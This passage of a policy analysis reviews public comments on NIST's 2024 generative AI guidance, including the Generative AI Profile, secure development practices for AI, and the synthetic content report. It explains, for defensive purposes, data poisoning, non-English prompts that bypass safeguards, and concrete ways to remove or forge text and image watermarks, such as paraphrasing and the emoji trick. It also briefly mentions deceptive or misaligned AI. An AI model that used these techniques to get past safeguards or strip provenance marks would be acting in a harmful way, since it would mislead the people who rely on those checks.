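These plans work only while the developer controls the model. Barrett and colleagues warned that if someone leaks the weights, the developer cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them. They wanted the largest and most capable models to get the longest and deepest testing before any open release. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to estimate the chance of theft or a leak when making major decisions, so weak security could count against training a model as well as releasing it.

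American Action Forum, a center-right think tank whose staff commented on the RFI, reported that Republican lawmakers and groups linked to the technology industry thought the order centralized power over new technologies and could harm investment. Most of the proposals in this section would have given agencies information but no veto over releases. NIST could have put many of them into voluntary guidance, but mandatory reporting depended on agencies with binding powers, such as BIS. The Future of Life Institute went further and wanted enforcement, because it did not trust companies to keep regulating themselves.

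## The case for putting present harms and individual rights first

Civil rights, privacy and consumer groups also wanted testing and disclosure, but they started from harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, and sexual images made without consent. Many of these harms depend on how someone uses a system, so testing the model alone can miss them. The groups wanted the people affected to help define and measure harm, and some doubted that voluntary guidance would restrain the companies responsible.

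In its request for information, NIST asked about bias, gender-based violence and human rights abuses as well as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, without ranking them.

Several of the best-known groups are not on NIST's list of commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions. National Nurses United is the only union on the list. According to the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference had commented on a draft policy by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on federal agencies' own use of AI.

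Groups other than unions also raised workers' interests. Data & Society wanted labor advocates among the experts who help govern generative AI, partly because of its effects on existing work practices. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, listed the displacement of human labor among its concerns.

### Harms that had already happened

In January 2024, while the RFI was open, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that faked President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Center for American Progress cited these calls, along with faked audio and images from the 2023 elections in Slovakia and Argentina. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) warned that people could use generative AI to harass, impersonate or blackmail others. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that models can memorize personal information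 from their training data and sometimes repeat it to users.

Data & Society found problems in the data that researchers use to build and test AI. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, contained bigoted labels. NIST's own test of face recognition programs included mugshots of minors.

These cases show that the harms were real, but not how common they were. The argument for putting present harms first also relied partly on forecasts. Public Knowledge wrote mostly about what generative AI could do, such as making disinformation cheaper to produce and harder to detect. Predicting this took less guesswork than predicting an engineered pandemic, because fraud and disinformation were already common and AI only had to make them easier.

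Much of the discrimination and surveillance came from older systems that score or classify people, but NIST was writing a companion on generative AI. CDT therefore asked NIST to treat generative AI as one part of general AI risk management. It cited a KPMG survey in which only 19 percent of organizations said they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risks well. Based on its conversations with people who work on AI, CDT feared that businesses would focus on chatbots and neglect the staff and procedures they needed for every kind of AI.

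### What tests of a model can miss

CDT argued that general models are harder to assess than programs built for one task. A résumé-scanning program might discriminate against applicants, but it is unlikely to encourage anyone to harm themselves. A foundation model might do either, and its developer often cannot foresee what other companies will build with it.

CDT also described conflicting research on whether bias in a foundation model carries over into products. Some studies found that it does, while others found that bias in products came almost entirely from the further training that adapts the model to a particular task. A good result on a bias test of the model may therefore be weak evidence that a hiring tool built on it is unbiased.

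Data & Society similarly objected that benchmarks can rank systems against each other but reveal little about whether a system suits its purpose, "which is where harm actually happens". It was also cautious about red-teaming, which it thought worked best when testers were looking for well-defined flaws, outsiders had access to the system, and the company had committed resources to fixing what the testers found.

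Even a test of the finished product can measure the wrong thing. CDT's example was fairness, which a company might measure by comparing how often two groups get a good outcome. A hiring program that recommended 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would be fair by that measure. It would still treat women badly if 27 of the recommended men were qualified but only 15 of the recommended women were, and it had rejected other qualified women. CDT wanted developers to use several measures, and to write down what they meant by fairness and the exact formula they used.

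The World Privacy Forum, a research group, had similar doubts about the tools that companies and governments use to check AI systems. It reviewed 18 of them in detail and found that seven mentioned or recommended at least one of three measures that researchers had criticized. One was the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The hiring program above would pass this test. The other two, SHAP and LIME, explain a single decision by approximating a complicated model with a simpler one, which can be misleading.

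The forum chose the 18 tools itself and counted mentions of faulty measures, so its figure does not show how often anyone relies on them. But six tools from national governments mentioned SHAP or LIME, so official endorsement did not guarantee quality. The forum asked NIST to create a way to test such tools and to develop standard labels explaining where each tool should and should not be used.

These criticisms apply less to tests for the most severe dangers. A developer can learn something before release about whether a chatbot can help someone reconstruct a virus, because that depends largely on the model. It is harder to predict whether a landlord will use the same chatbot to turn away certain tenants, since that depends on the landlord.

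Poor testing in less common languages matters for both kinds of harm, because it is unfair to the people who speak those languages and gives attackers a way around safeguards. CDT noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in other languages with a machine translation of an English exam, which could miss how native speakers write and what they know. Researchers had also found that prompts in other languages could get around safeguards that worked in English.

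### Who decides what counts as harm

Finding a flaw in ordinary software usually takes technical skill, but anyone who can write a sentence can find one in a chatbot. Data & Society therefore wanted simpler ways for the public to report bad outputs, and a platform for comparing how different models respond to the same prompt. Developers could use the collected prompts to test later models. Data & Society also suggested panels that would include people from communities technology had harmed before, and wanted them involved before release as well as after.

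The public has a harder time taking part in writing standards. CDT pointed out that a single document from the International Organization for Standardization can cost more than $200, on top of membership fees. It wanted NIST to recruit public interest groups and encourage them to lead technical committees, whereas ITI wanted industry and government experts to lead them. Public Knowledge worried that the largest companies would use the process to shut out competitors.

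The groups said less about how to choose representatives or how to handle disagreements among them. A panel can identify a harm that engineers overlooked, but someone still has to decide how much that harm matters compared with others.

CDT warned that ranking risks mainly by how many people they affect would lead companies to neglect harms to marginalized communities. A fault that affects 1 percent of a million users affects 10,000 people, but a ranking by numbers alone would put it behind a trivial fault that affects all million. CSET and Schuett and colleagues both wanted to consider the number of people affected. That is compatible with CDT's warning if companies also consider how badly each person is hurt and who the victims are.

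### Assessments, audits, data limits and redress

The groups' specific requests overlapped, but each had its own priorities.

| Commenter | Main requests |
|---|---|
| EPIC | Stronger standards for transparency, accountability and data minimization; impact assessments and testing of generative AI |
| CDT | Lists of harms matched to remedies; standard documentation; limits on personal data in training |
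| Data & Society | Impact assessments, outside audits, public participation and redress |
| Public Knowledge | Public training data; a government role in writing assessments |
| Center for American Progress | Safeguards for each type of use that affects safety or rights; user reports and appeals |
| World Privacy Forum | Testing and labeling of the tools that check AI systems |

BSA had also supported impact assessments, but only for high-risk systems, so the definition of high-risk would determine which systems are assessed. The Center for American Progress wanted NIST to borrow 22 categories from the OMB draft, including law enforcement, surveillance and emotion detection, and write safeguards for each. This would have saved NIST from drawing up its own list. Data & Society recommended both human rights assessments and algorithmic impact assessments, in which experts from several fields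 report on how a system is likely to affect people and society.

Data & Society thought the main obstacle to audits was access. A customer might hire an auditor, but the auditor would still need data from the developer, and contracts rarely provide for that. NIST has no enforcement powers and could not order a developer to cooperate, but asking it to publish model terms for companies to use in their contracts was practical.

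For redress, the Center for American Progress wanted every product built on a language model to have a button for reporting problems, with reports going to both the deployer and the developer. Users could also appeal, and a person would review the appeal. This would help someone whose chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it would do less for a job applicant who never sees the program that rejected them, or for the target of a faked image that someone else made. Data & Society asked more broadly for redress for anyone a deployed system harms, but did not describe how it would work.

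The groups' requests about data also conflicted, so NIST could not have fully satisfied all of them. CDT wanted developers to collect only what they needed, avoid sources full of personal details, leave out sensitive data such as biometrics, and remove items such as Social Security numbers. Public Knowledge wanted developers to publish their full training data, reasoning that outsiders could then examine it and that small developers would find this easier than writing reports about it. But if the data contained personal information, publishing it would spread that information further. The Center for American Progress wanted developers to keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for a limited time so that they could investigate abuse, which would also mean holding more personal data.

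### Voluntary guidance and its defenders

The Center for American Progress said that voluntary frameworks were no substitute for laws. It noted that OpenAI, Google and other developers had rules against misuse but did not explain in any detail what counted as a violation, how they investigated violations, or how they dealt with repeat offenders. Companies that built products on those developers' models faced few or no safety requirements. The center supported NIST's work as a first step because it expected new laws to face an "uphill battle".

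Public Knowledge also saw standards as a step toward regulation, ideally by an independent federal agency with its own experts. NIST could not create such an agency, but it could write standards that a regulator might later enforce. ITI and other industry groups worried that voluntary standards would become mandatory in this way.

All the comments were due on the same day, so few commenters answered one another directly. In its *Comments for the Record* (2024), American Action Forum urged NIST to put flexibility first, as industry groups did. Public Knowledge accepted part of the case for flexibility, asking NIST to hold the largest companies to the highest standards and to consider the needs of academics, small companies and developers of open models. But flexibility gives a company no reason to fix a problem that hurts other people and costs the company nothing.

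Twenty Republican state attorneys general argued that the president had no authority to impose mandatory testing and reporting on private companies, and that regulation should not suppress whatever the administration considered disinformation, according to the Utah Attorney General. Fox News quoted their warning to NIST not to "push a partisan agenda of censorship". Public Knowledge had called for robust content moderation standards, and the censorship objection is a serious one against giving officials a say over political speech. It has much less bearing on biased hiring programs or faked photographs used for blackmail.

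### How to spend NIST's time

The rights groups and the AI safety organizations both wanted developers to document their models, give outsiders access and track problems after release. CDT wanted deployers to have a way to tell developers about new problems. Similarly, Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report incidents to the authorities. CDT also noted that selecting training data carefully could protect privacy and make a model less useful for advanced biological or chemical synthesis.

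Outside testers would need different access for each purpose, however. To test for weapons risks, they might need a version of the model without its safeguards. To test for discrimination in hiring, they would need an employer's records of who applied and who was hired. NIST could recommend outside testing for both in general terms, but it would have to write detailed instructions for each separately.

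The two sides differed most over which work should come first. Pannu and colleagues wanted NIST to start with pandemics, and Schuett and colleagues commented only on dual-use foundation models. The Center for American Progress wanted elections to be a top priority, because more than 50 countries were due to vote in 2024. The division was not complete. The Future of Life Institute was also concerned about fraud, and neither CDT nor Public Knowledge asked NIST to drop its work on weapons.

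The rights groups had the better evidence in early 2024 because they could point to actual victims, while Esvelt and colleagues were worried mainly about future models. But audits, complaints and appeals work best for harms that happen often, because each case can help prevent the next. They are of little use against a pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone could complain. This is a good reason for NIST to start work on severe risks early, but it doesn't justify delaying everything else.

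NIST later decided to write separate guidelines on misuse, which made the boundary between the two kinds of harm more important. In September 2024, EPIC argued that bias was itself a misuse risk.

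## The draft generative AI profile and secure development practices

On April 29, 2024, three months after the request for information closed, NIST released drafts that companies could put into practice. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) covers a wide range of harms, including the weapons risks and discrimination that commenters had argued over. The secure development practices (SP 800-218A) deal more narrowly with protecting a model and its training data from attackers. NIST finished both on July 26, 2024, less than eight weeks after comments closed.

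NIST lists 82 comments on the profile, including ones from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI. NIST (2024) lists only 25 comments on the secure development practices, mostly from software and security companies and none from a university.

### How the profile works

A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology or setting. NIST's final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks and suggests actions under the framework's four functions. *Govern* covers an organization's policies and responsibilities. *Map* means working out what a system is for and what could go wrong, *Measure* means testing for those problems, and *Manage* means deciding what to do about them.

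Each action has a code. In MG-3.1-004, "MG" stands for Manage, "3.1" for a subcategory of the AI RMF, and "004" for the fourth action under it. NIST also tags each action with the risks it addresses. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to summarize patients' records. One risk is confabulation, NIST's term for a system confidently producing false content, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong treatment. Its staff could look up the actions with that tag and choose the ones that suit the hospital.

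A public working group with more than 2,500 members helped NIST with the draft profile. The group concentrated on governance, content provenance (where content comes from), testing before release, and disclosing incidents. Its focus on provenance probably explains why the draft had so many actions on that topic, which some commenters thought were premature.

### Half as many actions

The draft profile listed 13 risks and more than 400 actions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release for the drafts, *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. The final version listed 12 risks and just over 200 actions, according to NIST's July announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*.

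Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, and SIIA (2024) both counted 12 risks in the draft, so the 13 in the press release was probably a mistake, and NIST did not really remove a risk. It did cut the number of actions.

In the draft, NIST marked some subcategories as "foundational", which meant organizations should treat the actions under them as a minimum. SIIA counted more than 315 such actions and objected that this was too many. Murray and colleagues, six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, made the same complaint. If most actions are part of the minimum, the label does little to help a company decide where to start.

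Murray and colleagues wanted NIST to label individual actions as core or non-core, and to sort them by how experienced an organization had to be and how well developed the necessary technology was. A company can set up a user feedback form right away, but it may have to wait for better technology before it can reliably trace AI-generated content with watermarks or blockchain records. Some of NIST's advice also assumed internal audit teams or agreed levels of acceptable risk, which many developers did not yet have.

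SIIA had similar doubts about provenance and outside audits, since neither had standard methods. In an appendix, it listed more than 50 entries for NIST to refine. One action was for organizations to make their results reproducible, partly by sharing data publicly or privately. SIIA warned that this could create a security risk and expose valuable intellectual property.

The tags had errors too. Murray and colleagues found that NIST had linked a review of provenance techniques to information integrity but not to intellectual property, where it was also relevant. NIST had tagged another action with "Unknowns", which was not one of the 12 risks. A company that looked up a single risk could therefore miss actions that applied to that risk.

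NIST dropped the "foundational" label from the final version and calls everything on the list a suggested action. The entire final list is shorter than the draft's minimum set, so companies have less to read. But they still have to set their own priorities, because NIST did not adopt the "core" label either.

The shorter list was also less specific about bias, according to Oduro (2024), who compared the two versions for Data & Society in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*. NIST had cut back advice on bringing in experts from several fields, involving affected people, and testing for discrimination. Oduro accepted that the draft needed trimming but objected to these cuts. The comparison does not show that NIST cut material on bias more heavily than material on other subjects, since halving the list would have removed some detail about most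 risks.

Some people wanted more actions. One suggestion in *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, was to add continuous monitoring of autonomous systems and a built-in way for people to take control of them.

### Which risks belong on the list

NIST kept eight of the draft's risks under the same names and renamed the other four.

| Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 |
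|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Homogenization means that a model's outputs become too much alike.

The second and fourth changes are related. Murray and colleagues had pointed out that "toxicity" overlapped with dangerous recommendations, since both concern unwanted output, and suggested reserving the bias category for inequality and discrimination. NIST roughly followed this suggestion by moving hateful content into the category for dangerous and violent material. This makes it easier for a company to put one person in charge of each risk.

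NIST did not take all of the advice from Murray and colleagues. They thought that value chain problems, such as badly cleaned data from a supplier, were not a separate risk because they cause harm only by making other risks worse. NIST's final list of risks still includes them. NIST also kept models that help hackers and hackers who steal models together under information security, although these are different problems.

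Murray and colleagues proposed six additions: labor automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. Collective failure happens when many organizations rely on the same model. If the model is biased against a group of job applicants, for example, they may face the same obstacle at every employer that uses it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, asked for a category on misalignment. Its *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) defines misaligned AI systems as those whose goals or behavior do not match what people value, intend or expect.

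NIST added none of these. In the final profile, NIST does mention effects on labor markets and the danger of many organizations using one model, and its information integrity category covers large disinformation campaigns. But it limited the list to risks with existing evidence and excluded speculative ones from more advanced future systems, which rules out most of MIRI's concerns.

NIST did not apply this rule consistently. It begins its section on weapons with what generative AI may do "in the future" and concedes that existing tools lack some of the abilities it describes. NIST probably kept this section because the executive order named weapons. But the order also named models that evade human control through deception, and NIST left deception out of its final definition of "human-AI configuration", the category for problems in how people and AI systems interact. According to Murray and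 colleagues, the draft had included deceptive abilities in that category. The final definition covers people who trust a system too much, trust it too little or become emotionally attached to it.

Other commenters objected to having a new list. EPIC (2024) wanted NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF. SIIA wanted the same, but its reasons were that the AI RMF sorts risks by the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety and privacy, and that a separate list would need regular updates. It showed that all of the 12 risks except the environmental one fit under those qualities. NIST partly met SIIA's request by linking every risk to the framework's qualities, but it kept the list.

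SIIA also asked which systems the profile covered, because the draft generally used "generative AI" to mean dual-use foundation models. In the final version, the term generally means generative foundation models, with dual-use models as a subcategory. The broader meaning makes more sense because the profile also covers bias and privacy, which do not depend on whether a model is dangerous enough to meet the order's definition of dual-use.

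### Intellectual property

Public Knowledge argued that intellectual property differs from the other risks on NIST's list, though it did not ask NIST to remove it. The harm is almost entirely financial, and the law already gives companies a strong reason to avoid it. A copyright holder can win statutory damages, whereas a company may pay nothing for biased output. Companies might therefore spend too much effort on copyright and too little on the other risks. They might also train on a narrower range of material, which could make their models more biased.

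This is a good argument about where NIST's advice would be most useful. It is less convincing on how predictable the legal risk was, since SIIA pointed out that federal courts and the Copyright Office were still working through many of the questions. BSA (2024) also wanted NIST to support the full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted material. Three music industry bodies, whose members own much of this material, filed a joint comment on the draft.

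Public Knowledge objected to several actions on practical grounds. One was for companies to use training data that was "licensed or open source", but neither label settles whether a particular use is legal. Another was for them to track how many items in their data were covered by intellectual property rights. That would be impossible for a large data set, because each item might need its own legal analysis.

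### Chemical, biological and nuclear information

In the final profile, NIST cites the OpenAI and RAND studies as evidence that chatbots offered little more help than a search engine. It adds that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It also warns about biological design tools, as the Johns Hopkins researchers had.

A critic in *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* thought the draft gave too much weight to RAND's result, which applied only to models that people use through a developer's servers. An open-weight model without its safeguards might help more. NIST's final text limits the finding to the models of the time but does not say how the study participants used them.

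Action MG-3.1-007 shows how NIST's advice on this subject changed. In the draft, NIST told organizations to review their training data for CBRN information and intellectual property, and to scan the model's output for "plagiarized, trademarked, patented, licensed, or trade secret material". Public Knowledge wanted to replace "plagiarized" with "copyright infringing", because a model has no intention to plagiarize. SIIA listed the action among those to refine.

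The final version is MG-3.1-004, and NIST changed it in three ways:

- **Organizations need only take "reasonable measures".** Nobody can read every document in a training set of billions of pages, so the draft's plain instruction to review the data was hard to take literally.
- **They should remove the material where appropriate.** In the draft they had to look for it, but the action did not say what to do if they found it.
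- **They should prevent, flag or otherwise respond to output that reproduces training data.** A company can check for this by comparing the output with its own data. Under the draft, it would have had to recognize anyone's trade secret.

NIST kept the word "plagiarized", and in both versions the check on output is mainly about intellectual property. This action alone would not catch a model that pieced together instructions for a weapon from harmless sources, because the model would not be reproducing any one of them.

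### Developers, deployers and small firms

Below each table of actions, NIST lists the kinds of people who might carry them out. It sorts them by task, and a task such as "Governance and Oversight" can apply to a designer, a developer or a deployer. SIIA said this made the draft hard to use because, as industry groups had said before, developers and deployers control different things. SIIA wanted NIST to say who should take each action and to distinguish tools that a company uses internally from those it offers to the public.

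NIST acknowledged in the draft that some actions for developers might not apply to deployers, but the final version still leaves organizations to work out which ones apply to them. That is manageable for a company with a compliance department. Credo AI, which works on AI governance, also suggested ways to make the profile more usable for businesses (Gamboa, 2024, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*).

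The length of the draft was a bigger problem for small firms. If each of the 315 foundational actions took two hours, one employee would need about 16 weeks to complete them. SIIA asked NIST to consider whether some actions would burden small and medium-sized companies more than their benefits justified, and to write separate advice for those companies. SIIA expected the work on provenance and on detecting synthetic content to be the hardest. At the same two hours per action, the final list would take about ten weeks, which is still a lot for a company of ten people. A small firm would save more time if NIST told it which actions it could skip.

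The Professional Services Council, a trade association, asked NIST to add terms to the draft's glossary (PSC, 2024), and Public Knowledge asked it to define "open source" there. NIST instead removed the glossary from the profile and promised to publish one online.

### The secure development practices

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide to writing software with fewer security flaws. It adds practices, tasks, recommendations and notes. A company that already follows the framework can therefore keep its existing procedures and add the parts about AI.

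AI needs its own tasks because a developer can write flawless code and still end up with a compromised model. The model's behavior depends on its training data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the behavior. NIST gives the example of data that causes a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, a problem that checking the code would not reveal.

One of the added tasks is to analyze training data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it. Poisoning means planting examples that teach the model something wrong. Homogeneity means the examples are too similar, so the model may do badly on anything unusual. The U.S. Department of Commerce described this task in April, and NIST used the same terms in July. The task fared much better in the comment round than the profile's action on weapons information, probably because it specifies what developers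 should look for without requiring them to settle any legal question.

The task still requires a good deal of judgment. Bias and homogeneity can arise without an attacker, and a developer has to decide how much of either is acceptable. Poisoning can also be hard to find if an attacker has changed only a few examples among millions.

The practices are clearer than the profile about who should use them. The Printer Working Group (2024), which writes standards for printers, explained in a presentation that model makers, companies that build systems on those models, and buyers of those systems can use the practices to discuss security with one another. IBM had still wanted the draft to make roles clearer.

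### The plan for global standards

NIST finished the plan for global engagement on AI standards (AI 100-5) the same day as the other two documents. The draft sorted topics by whether they were ready for international standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, two of the ready topics were ways to show where digital content came from and shared practices for testing AI systems. Others needed more basic research first.

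SIIA agreed with the most urgent priorities but wanted more help for American participants, such as grants for small companies to attend international meetings. It recognized that NIST might need money or authority from Congress to provide this help. PSC wanted a larger role for trade associations and separate standards for particular industries. In the final plan, NIST suggested bringing in people from more fields and countries, which is closer to what civil society groups had asked for in their answers to the request for information.

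### Where the documents stand in 2026

All three documents are voluntary, so none ever had the force of a regulation. NIST still publishes the July 2024 text of the profile and has not marked it as withdrawn or replaced. The introduction still gives the revoked order as the reason for the profile.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. Making the same changes to the profile would affect at least three of the 12 risks it covers: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

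NIST had planned to add risks to the profile as evidence appeared. The section on weapons most needs such updates, because it relies on studies of chatbots available by early 2024, and models have improved greatly since. A company reading it in 2026 could easily underestimate the risk.

The secure development practices for AI may need an update because they were written to fit version 1.1 of NIST's general guide. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment*, NIST invited comments on a new version until January 30, 2026. NIST would have to check that the AI practices still match it.

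## Whether labels and detectors can identify AI-generated content

Several commenters on the generative AI profile doubted that companies could reliably trace AI-generated content. NIST examined the available tools in the fourth of its April 2024 drafts, the report on synthetic content (AI 100-4) that Biden had requested. The final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), followed in November. It describes techniques and their weaknesses but does not tell companies which to use.

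Labels work best when the person who made the content wants others to know where it came from. Someone making a convincing fake can often remove the label, or use a tool that never adds one. Detectors work without the maker's cooperation, but they make many mistakes.

NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft. Commenters included the companies Adobe and Truepic, the privacy groups EPIC and Future of Privacy Forum, and two groups that work against sexual exploitation, Thorn and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. No press freedom group is on the list.

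### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as when and where someone took a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so some systems add a digital signature. The signer's software uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute the signature from the photograph and its metadata. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the photograph or metadata has changed since signing. A certificate authority, which verifies identities, vouches that the key belongs to the named signer.

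The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free specification that toolmakers can use to record where an image, audio or video file came from and how people edited it.

Metadata is easy to remove. Social media platforms often strip it from uploads, sometimes to protect privacy, and plain text loses it when someone copies the words into another document. Readers therefore can't conclude much from a missing signature unless most genuine files have one.

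A valid signature can also accompany false information. It proves that the signer vouched for the metadata, but the signer may be lying or mistaken. A camera might sign a picture that its own AI software has altered. Thieves may be able to extract signing keys from cameras, which have to store them because they often work offline. Malicious software can show someone one file and sign another.

### Watermarks

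A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Some watermarks are visible logos, and others are changes too small for people to notice, such as altering the last binary digit of certain pixels. Anyone who knows which pixels were altered can overwrite those digits. Sturdier methods spread a pattern across the whole image, for example by hiding it in the random noise that many image generators start from.

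NIST describes a method of marking text through a chatbot's choice of words. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, software uses the preceding text to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the model favor the green ones. A detector that has the sorting rule then counts the green tokens.

Suppose half of all tokens are green. A person who writes 200 tokens will usually use between 86 and 114 green ones, so a text of that length with 140 is almost certainly watermarked. In a text of 20 tokens, the same proportion would be 14 green ones, and a person would use at least that many by chance about 6 percent of the time. The method also works only when there is some choice of words, so it cannot mark the answer to "1 + 1 =".

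Someone can remove a text watermark by having another model paraphrase the text. In one study that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20 percent for texts of about 225 words. Researchers found that in more practical settings, paraphrasing affected detection only slightly beyond about 400 words. A user can also ask the chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which makes the detector compute the green lists of favored words from the wrong preceding text.

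Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then removing the noise can erase any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. The proof does not cover watermarks hidden in the noise that an image generator starts from. Researchers have removed those too, but they needed enough access to the detector or a large collection of watermarked images.

Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one experiment, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors identified as carrying another model's watermark 80 percent of the time. An attacker can instead insert a few offensive words into text watermarked by a company's model without destroying the watermark, which could make the model appear to have written them.

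Developers can make watermarks harder to remove or forge by keeping their detectors private, but people then have to check with each developer separately. If a developer publishes its detector, an attacker can keep editing a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Most watermarks come from software that runs alongside the model, so anyone running an open-weight model can usually switch them off.

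### Detectors

Detectors that do not rely on marks look for signs of AI generation, such as inconsistent shadows, unusual pixel patterns or very predictable wording. They usually score each item, and the user chooses a cutoff above which to treat it as AI-generated.

Detectors do best on content from the generators they were trained on. In tests with images from other generators, one 2023 paper reported accuracy of 61 to 70 percent, and a 2022 paper reported 50 to 62 percent. Guessing would be right half the time if half the images were fake. Accuracy on video ranged from 62 to 99 percent, depending on the detector and the test.

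Several studies found that text detectors did little better than chance on short passages. With about 750 words, detectors had roughly a 90 percent chance of scoring a random AI-written text higher than a random human one. For the best detectors, that chance stayed at about 80 percent or above after paraphrasing. But detectors flagged English by non-native writers more often, and anyone with a model's weights can train it to evade a particular detector.

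People cannot reliably identify AI-generated content when labels and detectors fail. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly classified 61 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the language and subject. In another study that year, people did no better than chance.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1,000 are AI-generated. If its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones, it will flag 900 AI-generated images and 9,990 genuine ones.

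| | AI-generated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies about 99 percent of all the images correctly, but about 92 percent of the images it flags are genuine. If half of the million images were AI-generated, only about 1 percent of the flagged images would be genuine. To predict how often the detector's warnings will be right, the platform therefore needs to know both its error rates and roughly how common fakes are.

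A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, the detector would flag only about 100 genuine images. If it caught 500 fakes instead of 900, one in six of the images it flagged would still be genuine.

CDT's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) warned that error rates could "balloon" as platforms used these tools widely. In the final version, NIST added to its testing chapter that false positives can be extremely damaging. It noted that some researchers therefore report how many fakes a detector catches at a very low false-positive rate. This measure is more useful to a school than overall accuracy, for example, because a false positive could mean accusing an innocent student of cheating.

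### A shared standard and the privacy of authors

Signed metadata is much more useful if cameras, editing programs and platforms all preserve it, which is the main argument for a shared standard. C2PA was developing one, and Adobe had built it into its Firefly image generator. CDT also wanted tools to work across platforms, but it asked NIST to call for a process that included users, researchers and civil society as well as companies.

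The World Privacy Forum was wary of standards written outside recognized bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), particularly by organizations that might have to follow them. In the final version, NIST noted that the evaluation of C2PA's specification had mainly been done by C2PA itself, which considered how the specification might harm people. NIST suggested further analysis and red-teaming, and reported that C2PA was seeking adoption through ISO. Adoption would address the forum's objection about who approves the standard, but not its privacy concerns.

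The forum feared that metadata could identify authors by revealing exactly when and where they made a file. Its examples included job applications, immigration applications and medical scans. It also doubted that asking for users' consent would work well once their data had moved between systems and across borders. Metadata could also identify someone who photographs a protest under a repressive government. A newspaper could sign the picture in its own name, but a freelancer would have to manage a personal signing key or trust someone else with it.

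NIST repeated, almost word for word, the forum's warning that sharing metadata across systems creates many "windows" for legitimate and illegitimate access. It also acknowledged that nobody can enforce a specification's advice to let users opt in.

The privacy objection applies most strongly to records that identify a person, a place or a device. A watermark that shows only that AI generated an image reveals much less. Platforms could use such marks without requiring photographers to identify themselves, although the marks would not help a photographer prove that a picture was genuine.

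### What NIST changed

NIST's April draft was more optimistic than the final version on three points.

| Subject | April draft | November final |
|---|---|---|
| Removing watermarks | Attacks on cryptographically applied watermarks are "difficult to execute by comparison" | Researchers have consistently found most current methods vulnerable to removal |
| Signed metadata | A signature can provide confidence about the metadata's contents | A signature cannot verify that the metadata is accurate |
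| Sexual abuse images | Robust watermarks and signed metadata "could add barriers for malicious actors" | Offenders could remove such barriers fairly easily unless models irreversibly mark their own images |

The first change was partly one of emphasis, since the draft already described successful attacks on many watermarks. The third was more substantial and made the final version more consistent. In the draft, NIST acknowledged that most offenders used open-source tools and could easily remove the safeguards, but it still expected marks to hinder them.

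Partnership on AI's *Comments to NIST Report on Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) asked NIST to use the terms "direct" and "indirect" disclosure consistently. The final version of NIST's report uses "direct disclosure" for a label that people can see and "indirect disclosure" for a machine-readable signal, such as a hidden watermark. A platform can read the signal correctly and still confuse people with the label. NIST cites a study in which people trusted even honest media less when its provenance information was marked as incomplete or false than when they saw no provenance information. If that effect is common, a faulty labeling system could be worse than having no labeling system.

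### Sexual images and training data

A label does little for the victim of a faked sexual image, which can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake. Offenders could also mark photographs of real child abuse as AI-generated to make an investigation less likely. Prevention therefore matters more than labeling for these images, and it can start with the training data.

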